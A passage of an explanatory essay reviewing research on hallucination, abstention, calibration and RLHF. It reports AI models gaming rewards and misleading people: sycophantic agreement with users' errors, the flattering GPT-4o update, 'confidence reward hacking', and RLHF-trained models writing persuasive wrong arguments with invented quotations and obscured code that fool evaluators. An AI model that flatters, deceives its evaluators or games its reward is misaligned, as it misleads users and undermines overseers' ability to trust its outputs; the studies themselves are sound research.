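In one of Schulman's examples, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, a rater answers a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film by writing *Solo*, and the model is trained to imitate that answer. If the model learned the title in pretraining, this teaches it the useful habit of answering questions with what it has learned. If it did not, the same training pushes it to produce a name it has no basis for. It might memorise this one answer, which does little good because users will ask about other films, or it might pick up the general habit of naming something plausible. Goldberg calls this teaching the model to "lie", even though the rater's answer was true.

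The opposite mistake occurs when the rater writes "I don't know" for a film that the model could have named, which teaches the model to withhold what it has learned. Goldberg expects both mistakes when developers train one model on another's answers, as many were doing with ChatGPT's in 2023. Because the two models have learned different facts, the imitator copies both answers it has no basis for and abstentions on questions it could have answered.

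A rater can't avoid these faults by being careful, because the rater doesn't know what the model has learned. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring the model's own answers, which only requires knowing whether each answer is right. Invented answers are usually wrong and score badly, so over many questions the model does better by relying on what it has learned or by abstaining.

Goldberg limits the argument to questions that a model answers from memory. When the prompt contains the source text, the rater can see all the information the model is meant to use, and Goldberg thinks imitation works well. This answers most of an objection posted by a reader under his essay, that InstructGPT made up less after training on demonstrations alone than after RLHF. Those figures were for answers that should have come from the prompt. On TruthfulQA, which tests memory, the model did better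 after RLHF.

A model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for saying it, just as no reward could get the counting model to say that bears hibernate. Goldberg therefore suggests starting with some demonstrations of abstaining. According to Schulman, demonstrations teach the model how to express uncertainty, and reinforcement learning teaches it when to do so.

### When an answer is worth giving

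Goldberg proposes a high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strong penalty for an error. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)L.

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when p > L/(1 + L).

A model asked which crime sent Tomas to prison in the invented novel *The Ferry at Orrin* might give arson a 40% chance and spread the rest over smuggling, theft and other crimes.

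| Penalty L | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | Average reward for answering "arson" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.1 | Guess |
| 1 | 50% | −0.2 | Abstain |
| 3 | 75% | −1.4 | Abstain |

With no penalty for errors, even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right is worth making. A developer who wants the model to answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t can set the penalty L to t/(1 − t), so a threshold of 80% needs a penalty of 4. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes this form of the rule from Kalai and colleagues, who want benchmarks to state their penalties.

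The rule applies to new questions. If a question comes up repeatedly in training, the model could learn the right answer, since that earns the most reward. It can also learn a policy for acting on its own uncertainty, which, unlike a memorized answer, can carry over to other questions.

Ordinary RLHF doesn't let developers choose L directly, because the rewards come from raters' comparisons. Suppose raters prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" 95% of the time, but prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer only 60% of the time because they often miss the error. By the reward-model formula given earlier, the gaps in reward are 2.94 and 0.41. Dividing the smaller by the larger gives an L of 0.14. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the starting model, guessing then earns more reward on average than "I don't know" whenever the chance of being right is above 12%. If raters rejected wrong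 answers 95% of the time, the threshold would be 50%. Schulman complained that a reward model built on rankings gives no effective signal of how much better one answer is than another. In this example, the smaller gap reflects how reliably raters spot an error and doesn't measure how much harm the error would do.

### Whether a model can tell what it has learned

Teaching a model to say it does not know works only if something in the network tracks how likely its answer is to be right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had already looked for such a signal in Anthropic's models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters.

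The researchers had a model answer a question, then asked it whether the answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". This probability was typically near 50% and poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples. The estimates improved when the prompt included examples, and also when it listed five of the model's own attempts at the question. When the largest model gave an answer more than a 50% probability of being true, that answer was right far more often than its answers in general.

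Deciding whether to answer is a different task, because the model has no proposed answer to inspect. To train a model to do this, Kadavath and colleagues had it answer each question in TriviaQA, a large set of quiz questions, 30 times. If 20 answers were right and 10 wrong, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data. They attached an extra output to the model and trained it to predict the label from the question alone.

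The table shows how well the largest model's predictions separated questions it usually got right from those it didn't. A score of 1 means every question of the first kind got a higher prediction than every question of the second kind, and 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
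| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The model's predictions of whether it can answer a question are clearly informative for trivia, and some of this ability carries over to new kinds of question, but calibration carried over badly. After training on trivia alone, the predictions were mostly too low for other tasks, and low across the board for story completion. A model that used a fixed threshold on these predictions to decide when to answer would decline many questions it could have answered.

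The signal might also reflect how hard a question is for anyone, rather than what this model has learned. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, but swapping the two models' training labels had a related effect that the researchers describe as small. A sense of general difficulty may often be enough for deciding when to abstain, since the plot of a forgotten novel is hard for every model.

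The team also looked briefly at models trained with RLHF. Their calibration seemed very poor, but spreading out their probabilities by one fixed amount largely repaired it on three tests. That form of RLHF had apparently made the models overconfident, but their probabilities still carried information about which answers were right.

### Training on facts that the model has not learned

Schulman and Goldberg argued from how training works and had little direct evidence. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested their argument on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used short questions built from a database of facts, such as who founded an organisation or where a place is. They collected 170 answers to each question from the model, using ten different prompts, and classed the fact as unknown if none was right,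 which was the case for 36% of the facts.

The researchers then trained the model on sets of correct answers that were the same size but contained different shares of unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after five to ten passes through the training data, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown facts had done almost no harm, since leaving them out gave nearly the same accuracy.

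Further training caused the harm. After 50 passes the model could reproduce every training answer, but when half the facts had been unknown, its accuracy on the separate questions had dropped from 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy changed almost linearly with the number of known and unknown facts learned. Learning unknown facts that made up a tenth of the training set lowered accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points, while learning the same number of known facts raised it by about 0.7.

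The damage is clearest in a model trained only on unknown facts, which learned those facts but got much worse at recalling old ones. On questions that the original model had always answered correctly, it scored 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. This result counts against an argument made by some readers of Goldberg's essay, that the problem should go away if training changed the whole network because the model would then learn the new facts as well. The effect also spread to kinds of question that weren't in the training data. One possible reason is that after a model learns new facts, it gives their answers a higher probability in unrelated contexts too, a finding from work cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025).

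These results support the argument, though they measure a slightly different harm. Schulman and Goldberg predicted that a model trained on answers beyond its knowledge would learn to make things up. Gekhman's team mainly showed that such a model forgets, or stops using, things it used to recall, and that stopping training early prevents most of this. But stopping early did not keep the model from guessing. Every demonstration contained an answer, so the model answered every test question, and even at its best it got 57% of them wrong. The experiment tested only one model and only short answers. Meta's developers still seem to have applied the lesson. According to Gekhman and colleagues, they kept the example answers used to train Llama 3 in line with what it had learned in pretraining.

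In the same experiment, demonstrations worked best when they used facts that the model recalled with some prompts and not others. Training on these facts gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts the model always got right, mainly because the model became better at recalling other facts of this kind. This fits OpenAI's remark about "unlocking" abilities, and suggests that demonstrations are a poor way to teach a model the plot of a novel it has never come across.

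### What a model falls back on

Demonstrations can't easily teach a model unfamiliar facts, but they may teach it how to guess. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) suggest that a model reduces its loss on unfamiliar examples by learning the best blind guess for all of them together, and later gives that guess when asked about anything unfamiliar.

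They tested this by training two versions of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In the first model's training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and in the second's they were always B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's answers approached an even spread, while the second's approached half B and half C. Both models still favoured the right letter on familiar questions.

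The same thing happened with "I don't know". When the researchers used it as the answer to unfamiliar trivia questions, the model learned to abstain more often as questions became less familiar. When they used it for the same number of questions chosen without regard to familiarity, the model abstained about equally often on easy and hard ones. So even many demonstrations of "I don't know" won't be enough unless raters write them for questions that this particular model can't answer.

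Kang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with two sets of rewards. In both, a correct answer scored 2 and an error scored −3. The model guessed at random on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, and abstained when abstaining scored 0. The threshold rule predicts both results. A blind guess among four options scores −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 and worse than 0. With abstention at 0, these rewards correspond to an L of 1.5, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 60%.

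### Teaching abstention by imitation

Developers can find out what a model has learned by asking it questions. This weakens Goldberg's argument that they "must" use reinforcement learning for questions answered from memory because nobody knows what the model has learned. Gekhman and colleagues questioned their model to sort their facts into known and unknown, then replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The rows below, calculated from their figures, are for training sets in which half the facts were unknown, with training stopped at the best point.

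| Answer given for unknown facts in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The change reduced correct answers by about 7 percentage points and wrong answers by about 35. Under the scoring above, the abstaining model is better when L is above about 0.2. Longer training also stopped reducing the model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

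In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) built a training method on the same idea. They ran a base model once on each training question and compared its answer with the correct one. Then they trained it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. At test time the model answers and then states whether it is sure, and a developer can treat the unsure answers as abstentions.

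The score measures how well the model's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones, with 100 for a perfect ordering. On multiple-choice questions in subjects it had trained on, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 with the method, compared with 51.9 after ordinary training on the same questions. In new subjects it scored 77.4, compared with 67.4. On a set of simple factual questions, the gain within familiar topics was under half a point. In new topics, the 13-billion-parameter model gained 13 points, but the 7-billion-parameter model lost more than three. The method works, but how well it carries over to new material seems to vary between models.

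Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that doesn't check the model's answers. They asked each question ten times, measured how much the answers varied, and labelled the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure". This did better than the original method in eight of twelve comparisons. The training examples still contained correct answers, but nobody had to judge whether the model's own attempts were right. However, a model that has absorbed a popular misconception might give the same wrong answer all ten times, and this method would then train it to say that it is sure.

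Imitation can therefore teach abstention if the examples come from the model's own successes and failures, which is more than Goldberg's argument suggests. This approach is harder to extend to long answers. A model that has learned only part of a plot should give that part and leave out the rest, rather than reply "I don't know". Writing thousands of demonstrations limited to what one model has learned would be expensive. Rewarding each correct claim and penalizing each wrong one avoids that work.

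### Rewarding plot summaries claim by claim

Kang and colleagues tried such a reward on summaries of books and films, so their experiment is the most relevant of these to Nelson's examples. They trained Llama 2 7B on existing plot summaries, then used reinforcement learning with a reward model trained to predict a score that adds 2 points for each correct claim and subtracts 3 for each wrong one. The scores in the reward model's training data came from an automated version of FActScore, Min and colleagues' claim-checking method.

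The study compared two reward models that both started from Llama 2 7B and learned from FActScore's labels. One was trained on summaries written by GPT-3.5, the other on summaries written by Llama 2 itself. GPT-3.5 had learned plots that Llama 2 hadn't, so its summaries contained correct claims that a reward model based on Llama 2 could not check. The reward model trained on these summaries learned to give high scores to unfamiliar material in general. Llama 2's own statements about unfamiliar works were mostly wrong, so the reward model trained on them learned to give such material low scores.

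| Training | True claims in plot summaries | True claims in biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 45% | 47% |
| Plus rewards learned from GPT-3.5's answers | 54% | 53% |
| Plus rewards learned from Llama 2's own answers | 80% | 64% |

Compared with the model trained only on demonstrations, the model trained with the better reward model made far fewer false claims and at least as many true ones. Its summaries became vaguer as the works became less familiar. For *The Whales of August*, the model trained only on demonstrations named a town and both of the main characters. The model trained with reinforcement learning wrote only that the film is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine. One reason for caution is that FActScore was used both to label the training data and to score the test, so the model may have learned to exploit FActScore's blind spots.

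No rater took part in the reinforcement learning. Schulman's argument depends on a signal about whether the model's own answers are correct, and in this experiment a program supplied it by checking claims against reference text. Human knowledge was still essential, because people had written that text, as they had written the quiz answers that Kadavath's and Gekhman's teams used. But by feedback Nelson meant people judging the chatbot's own answers, and Schulman's argument doesn't depend on that. The researchers did have to decide how much worse an error is than an omission, which they set with two numbers.

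### Later tests with automatic scoring

By 2025 developers were training models to reason with rewards that a program could calculate, often simply 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, which is the case where L is zero. In the MIT EECS article *Teaching AI models to say “I'm not sure”*, the researcher Mehul Damani blames this kind of reward for models that guess when they are unsure. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) likewise write that reinforcement learning has made models better at complex reasoning but more prone to hallucinate. To fix this, they use more reinforcement learning with different rewards, training recall on trivia questions and faithfulness to a source on long web texts.

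*TruthRL*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, comes closest to Goldberg's proposal. It rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and accepts "I don't know" when the model is uncertain. This reduced wrong answers across several question-answering tests. The case for reinforcement learning has held up fairly well, though with automatic scoring instead of human raters.

Damani's team has the model state a confidence with every answer and scores that as well. If the stated confidence is c, the penalty is (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one, a measure known as the Brier score. Used alone, this measure can favour a deliberately wrong answer over an honest one, which Tan and colleagues call confidence reward hacking. If an honest answer has a 40% chance of being right, the lowest average penalty is 0.24, which the model gets by stating 40%. If it instead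 gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states a confidence of zero, it gets no penalty.

Damani's team adds a reward of 1 for a correct answer, which removes the incentive to give a wrong answer on purpose. The honest 40% answer then scores 0.16 on average, while the deliberate error still scores 0. In general, an honest answer with probability p of being correct scores p² on average, so improving the chance of being right always raises the expected score. Tan and colleagues report that this kind of hacking occurs on practical datasets when the rewards allow it, and is less likely with rewards designed to prevent it.

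## 2022 to 2026: when human raters reward confident errors

The rewards described in the last section depend on a person or program knowing which answers are right. In RLHF, a rater has to judge this, and may have only a few minutes and may never have heard of the subject. A rater who doesn't check an answer can only judge it by how it looks.

Suppose a model has two ways of ending its summary of *The Ferry at Orrin*, the invented novel. One says that Tomas drowns, which is false. The other says that Marta takes him over the border and that his later fate is unclear to the model. A rater who knows the book picks the second. A rater who doesn't may well prefer the first, which at least has an ending. If raters can tell which summary is accurate in a share k of comparisons, and otherwise choose the confident one with probability a, they choose the accurate summary with probability

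k + (1 − k)(1 − a).

The figures in the table below are for a = 70% and β = 0.5, assuming that the model starts out equally likely to give either summary and that the reward model learns the raters' choices exactly.

| Comparisons in which raters can tell | Raters choose the accurate summary | Model gives the accurate summary after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 26% |
| 30% | 51% | 52% |
| 50% | 65% | 78% |
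| 90% | 93% | 99% |

The break-even point is k = 1 − 1/(2a), or about 29% here. When k is below that, training makes the model less accurate, and a better reward model would only reproduce the raters' mistake more accurately. Raters who guess at random when they can't tell do much less damage, because a is then 50% and the break-even point is zero. Random mistakes weaken the training signal but don't reverse it, as mistakes that consistently lean the same way can.

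### Assertive wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports such a bias. The researchers first collected judgements on 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers scored each text's quality from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked, and another group marked errors of ten kinds. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

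That could mean raters don't mind factual errors or don't notice them. A second experiment suggests they often don't notice. The researchers gave models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, had crowdworkers mark the errors, and then carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The figures exclude refusals.

| Tone the model was told to use | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
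|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order from the researchers. Cautious answers had the fewest errors, apparently because they were shorter and contained fewer claims, yet crowdworkers marked the most errors in them. A reward model trained on these marks would learn to treat an assertive tone as a sign of accuracy.

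The crowdworkers were paying attention. When the researchers deliberately included an answer to a different prompt, the workers scored it lower than the other answer in the pair over 97% of the time. The researchers also instructed them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But the workers earned £0.60 per pair, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair must have taken under three minutes, which is little time to check two texts for seven kinds of error.

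Hosking and colleagues suggest improving ratings by training and paying a selected pool of raters, or by combining several people's judgements. Their figures give some support to the first idea, since the researchers found factual errors in nearly five times as many ordinary answers as the crowdworkers did. However, the researchers knew what they were testing, and they concede that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. Combining judgements looks less promising for this problem, since the team already pooled several ratings of each text, and pooling can't remove a bias that most raters share.

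Another reply is to show raters the source beside the answer. The same experiment partly tests this, because crowdworkers also marked places where an answer misrepresented the request, which often included a news article or a product specification. They found such errors in 5.0% of ordinary answers, while the researchers found them in 15.2%. The crowdworkers' rate was about a third of the researchers', compared with a fifth for factual errors, so having the material on the screen may help a little. For assertive answers, though, the figures were 2.6% and 19.3%, so raters evidently don't check everything they could.

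A checklist of errors may also help. Crowdworkers who had just gone through one gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely than the scores of people who only rated quality. A checklist can make raters give more weight to the errors they have found, but they can still miss others.

RLHF may pass this bias on to models, but this is less certain. Assertiveness and quality scores were correlated at 0.68, but good answers may just sound more assertive. Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than a Cohere model at the same level of quality. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only a hint, and the researchers call it preliminary.

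### Agreement with the user

Raters may also favour answers that agree with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all of them were sycophantic. When the user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, most for Llama 2 and least for GPT-4.

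Assistants make these errors even about facts they can state correctly. The researchers chose 15 famous poems that every assistant could attribute to the right poet. When a user credited one to the wrong poet, the assistants often analysed it as that poet's work without correcting the user.

To see whether raters had encouraged this, the team took 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train reward models. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model used those labels to predict the rater's choice and got 71.3% of new cases right, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

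Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers, which conflicts with a preference for agreement only when the user is wrong.

The reward model behind Claude 2 had a similar mixture of preferences. Optimising answers against it increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. The researchers also generated several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. These answers were less truthful than those the same reward model picked after the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the prompt, so the model must have carried some information about truth that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect. When people chose between a correction and a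 well-written answer that confirmed a misconception, they tended to prefer the correction, but not reliably.

A later analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), examines the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used and two others, and considers whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The answers raters preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. On this evidence, raters put some pressure on models to agree, but only in certain kinds of conversation, and much of that pressure is harmless.

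### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Nelson counts ordinary users among the people whose feedback teaches a chatbot. Their ratings helped make GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic in an update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

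In an account published that May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user ratings can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

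Ratings are also part of why OpenAI didn't catch the problem before release. The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because the numbers were favourable.

The case is about flattery more than factual accuracy, and because OpenAI changed several things at once, nobody outside the company can say how much of the harm came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It shows that adding feedback can make a model worse, even when the feedback comes from many people. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a plot summary of a novel they haven't read is rating how satisfying the summary was.

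### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the source of the multiple-choice graphs mentioned earlier, measures the loss of calibration with the usual metric, expected calibration error. To calculate it, testers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. GPT-4's calibration error rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after reinforcement learning, so the average gap grew from less than one percentage point to more than seven.

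RLHF could have this effect even if raters did not prefer confident wording. Suppose a base model gives "arson" a 60% chance of being Tomas's crime and "smuggling" 40%, and that on questions of this kind, answers it gives a 60% chance are right 60% of the time. Suppose too that raters know no more than the model and choose arson in 60% of comparisons, so their labels add no information. By the reward-model formula, the gap in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or log 1.5. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the original odds of 1.5 by 1.5², or 2.25, which gives new odds of 3.375. The model now gives arson a 77% chance, but such answers are still right only 60% of the time.

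Training under these assumptions raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales them to sum to one. When β is 0.5, the power is 3, as if the model had counted the same evidence three times. The same correction would undo this for every question, which may be why a fixed correction largely repaired the probabilities from Anthropic's models in Kadavath's tests.

The GPT-4 measurement compares the model before and after a whole course of training, so it doesn't isolate the raters' contribution. It is also based on the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, which users never see. The confidence that a chatbot states in words is sometimes better calibrated than its probabilities, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026).

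Newer calibration figures from developers are hard to find. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they offer this as an illustration, not a full survey. They also write that standard training will keep damaging calibration until developers measure it. They may be right, but their position paper includes no experiments, and its evidence about RLHF in general comes mainly from the GPT-4 report.

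In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to damage a model's calibration on purpose, with little success. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, plus a bonus for confident language. On 1,000 exam questions, the expected calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.38). The "collapse" in the title is therefore a prediction about longer training. The reward was artificial, no raters took part, and the test measured the probabilities of answer options while the reward acted on the model's wording. The result doesn't show that RLHF is harmless, but it suggests that a short course of bad rewards needn't ruin a model's calibration.

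Other papers treat the harm as established. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that confident fabrication is a structural consequence of RLHF because raters penalise admissions of uncertainty and nothing in their preferences encodes truth. DeVilling measures neither effect. Sharma's analysis contradicts the second claim, since it found that truthfulness made an answer more likely to be chosen. For the first, DeVilling cites Stiennon and colleagues, but their raters compared summaries of Reddit posts, not hedged answers with confident ones. InstructGPT's raters were told to reward humility, which seems to have made the model hedge too much.

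In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical version of the argument. They model a system that can't distinguish approval from accuracy and gets biased feedback, and prove that sycophancy can then be a stable outcome of learning. The proof helps explain why sycophancy might persist under these conditions, but how often real raters give such biased feedback would have to be measured.

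### Wrong answers that pass inspection

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of whether RLHF makes errors harder to catch. In one task, a model chose between two possible answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, and evaluators could read the story but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, models wrote programs, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests.

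The researchers trained the story model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such stories, and the other on general comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The researchers had too few human labels to train a reward model for programs. They had found that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

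| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF | Change in approval of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Real accuracy hardly changed in any of the three. With the first reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the outputs, which is worse than chance.

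The evaluators' comments give some idea of how this happened. Before RLHF, the story model's arguments for wrong answers were often incoherent, and one defended the first option and then the second. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and included invented quotations or statistics. The programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests. One faulty program passed all of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The faulty program written before RLHF had passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout revealed the mistake.

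As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for answers that were correct. Accuracy then improved, and raters' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. The problem therefore probably came from the gap between what earned the reward and what was true, rather than from the training method.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seriously challenge the size of that gap in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They read the code and found that it cut off each story after a few hundred tokens during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given only the question, the options and the argument, without the story. Neither the model nor its reward model usually had enough information to identify the right answer, so the main thing left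 to learn was persuasiveness. This also explains why accuracy in the general setting stayed near 50%, the score for guessing.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated that experiment with the full story available to both the model and the reward model. They also used a newer base model and had it reason in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the full stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed only a little above chance, so most of the gain seems to have come from access to the text.

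This doesn't refute the original result. The challengers had a limited budget, reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They found a milder fault in the programming setting, where the code cut off about a third of the problems. They also accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial products trained on user ratings. But they dispute how much it happens in ordinary RLHF with hired raters, and their doubts seem justified.

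The two studies are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Training against a judge that couldn't see the story made a model more persuasive, while training against one that could made a model more accurate. But the judge that could see the story was a reward model, which can process a whole story every time, whereas hired raters get tired and have deadlines.

### Time, smaller questions and help from AI

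Wen's evaluators were native English speakers who had passed a screening, and they could see the source beside the answer. They earned twice as much for a correct judgement. They still approved more than 40% of wrong story answers before the model had any RLHF training. Time was probably the main obstacle. OpenAI's raters took two and a half minutes to read 600 tokens of a novel, and at that pace a 5,000-token story takes about 21 minutes. The correct answers in the dataset came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit, so people can evidently answer such questions given enough time.

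Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so they can't say how much extra time the students would have needed to judge the programs accurately. The students spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes judging them.

Asking raters about one claim at a time would reduce how much they have to read. A rater who only has to decide whether Tomas drowns can turn to the last chapter, and a confident tone elsewhere in the summary is less likely to influence the verdict. However, Wen's team asked for a single verdict on each output and said that finer-grained feedback still had to be tested against misleading answers. This approach also wouldn't help a rater who has no copy of the novel.

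AI systems can help human raters by pointing out flaws, writing tests or arguing the other side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about stories that the human judges couldn't read. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. But the debaters could support their arguments with quotations that a program had checked against the text, so the judges had some reliable evidence. Wen and colleagues write that, apart from one study of model-written criticism, most work on such aids hasn't tested them on subtle errors that mislead people, which are the errors that matter most here.

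When these remedies work, it is because they make it easier for raters to tell whether an answer is right. Nelson's argument leaves out this condition. Ratings can teach a model to prefer the true ending of a novel if raters have read the book, or have a trustworthy account of it and time to consult it. If they can't check the ending and they lean towards the more confident summary, collecting more of their ratings will make the model more confident without making it more accurate.

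## 2022 to 2026: training for accuracy without human raters

If raters can't check an answer, developers can try to get labels elsewhere. Since 2022 researchers have taken them from the model's own judgements, reference texts and signals inside the network. These experiments test the "human" part of Nelson's claim. If a model becomes more accurate without anyone rating its answers, training may still need labels, but not from human raters.

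### Looking for truth inside the network

As a model reads a text, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to use these numbers to tell true statements from false ones, without labels or the model's own answers.

Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" A program writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once followed by "No", and records the model's activations at the end of each version. The versions differ most obviously in their last word, so the researchers remove that difference by subtracting the average "Yes" activations from those of each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". They then fit a probe, a simple formula that turns a weighted sum of the activations into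 a probability that the version is true.

Call these probabilities p₁ for "Yes" and p₂ for "No". Exactly one version is true, so the researchers look for weights that minimise

loss = [p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + [the smaller of p₁ and p₂]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second discourages the probe from assigning 0.5 to both versions. The loss is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.45 for 0.9 and 0.9.

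Across five models and ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and probes trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%, so the probes trained without labels closed about a quarter of the gap between those two figures. Most of the datasets asked about a supplied text, for example whether a film review was positive, so the results are little evidence of how well the method works for recalling facts.

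The search separates statements into two groups but doesn't show which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to score both possibilities and kept the better one. This choice required only one bit of information per test, and they describe a way that could in principle avoid it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, found the more serious problem that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any property that splits the questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. If the probe outputs p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0 for the even questions, and the reverse for the odd ones, both terms of the loss are zero, although the probe has nothing to do with mammals.

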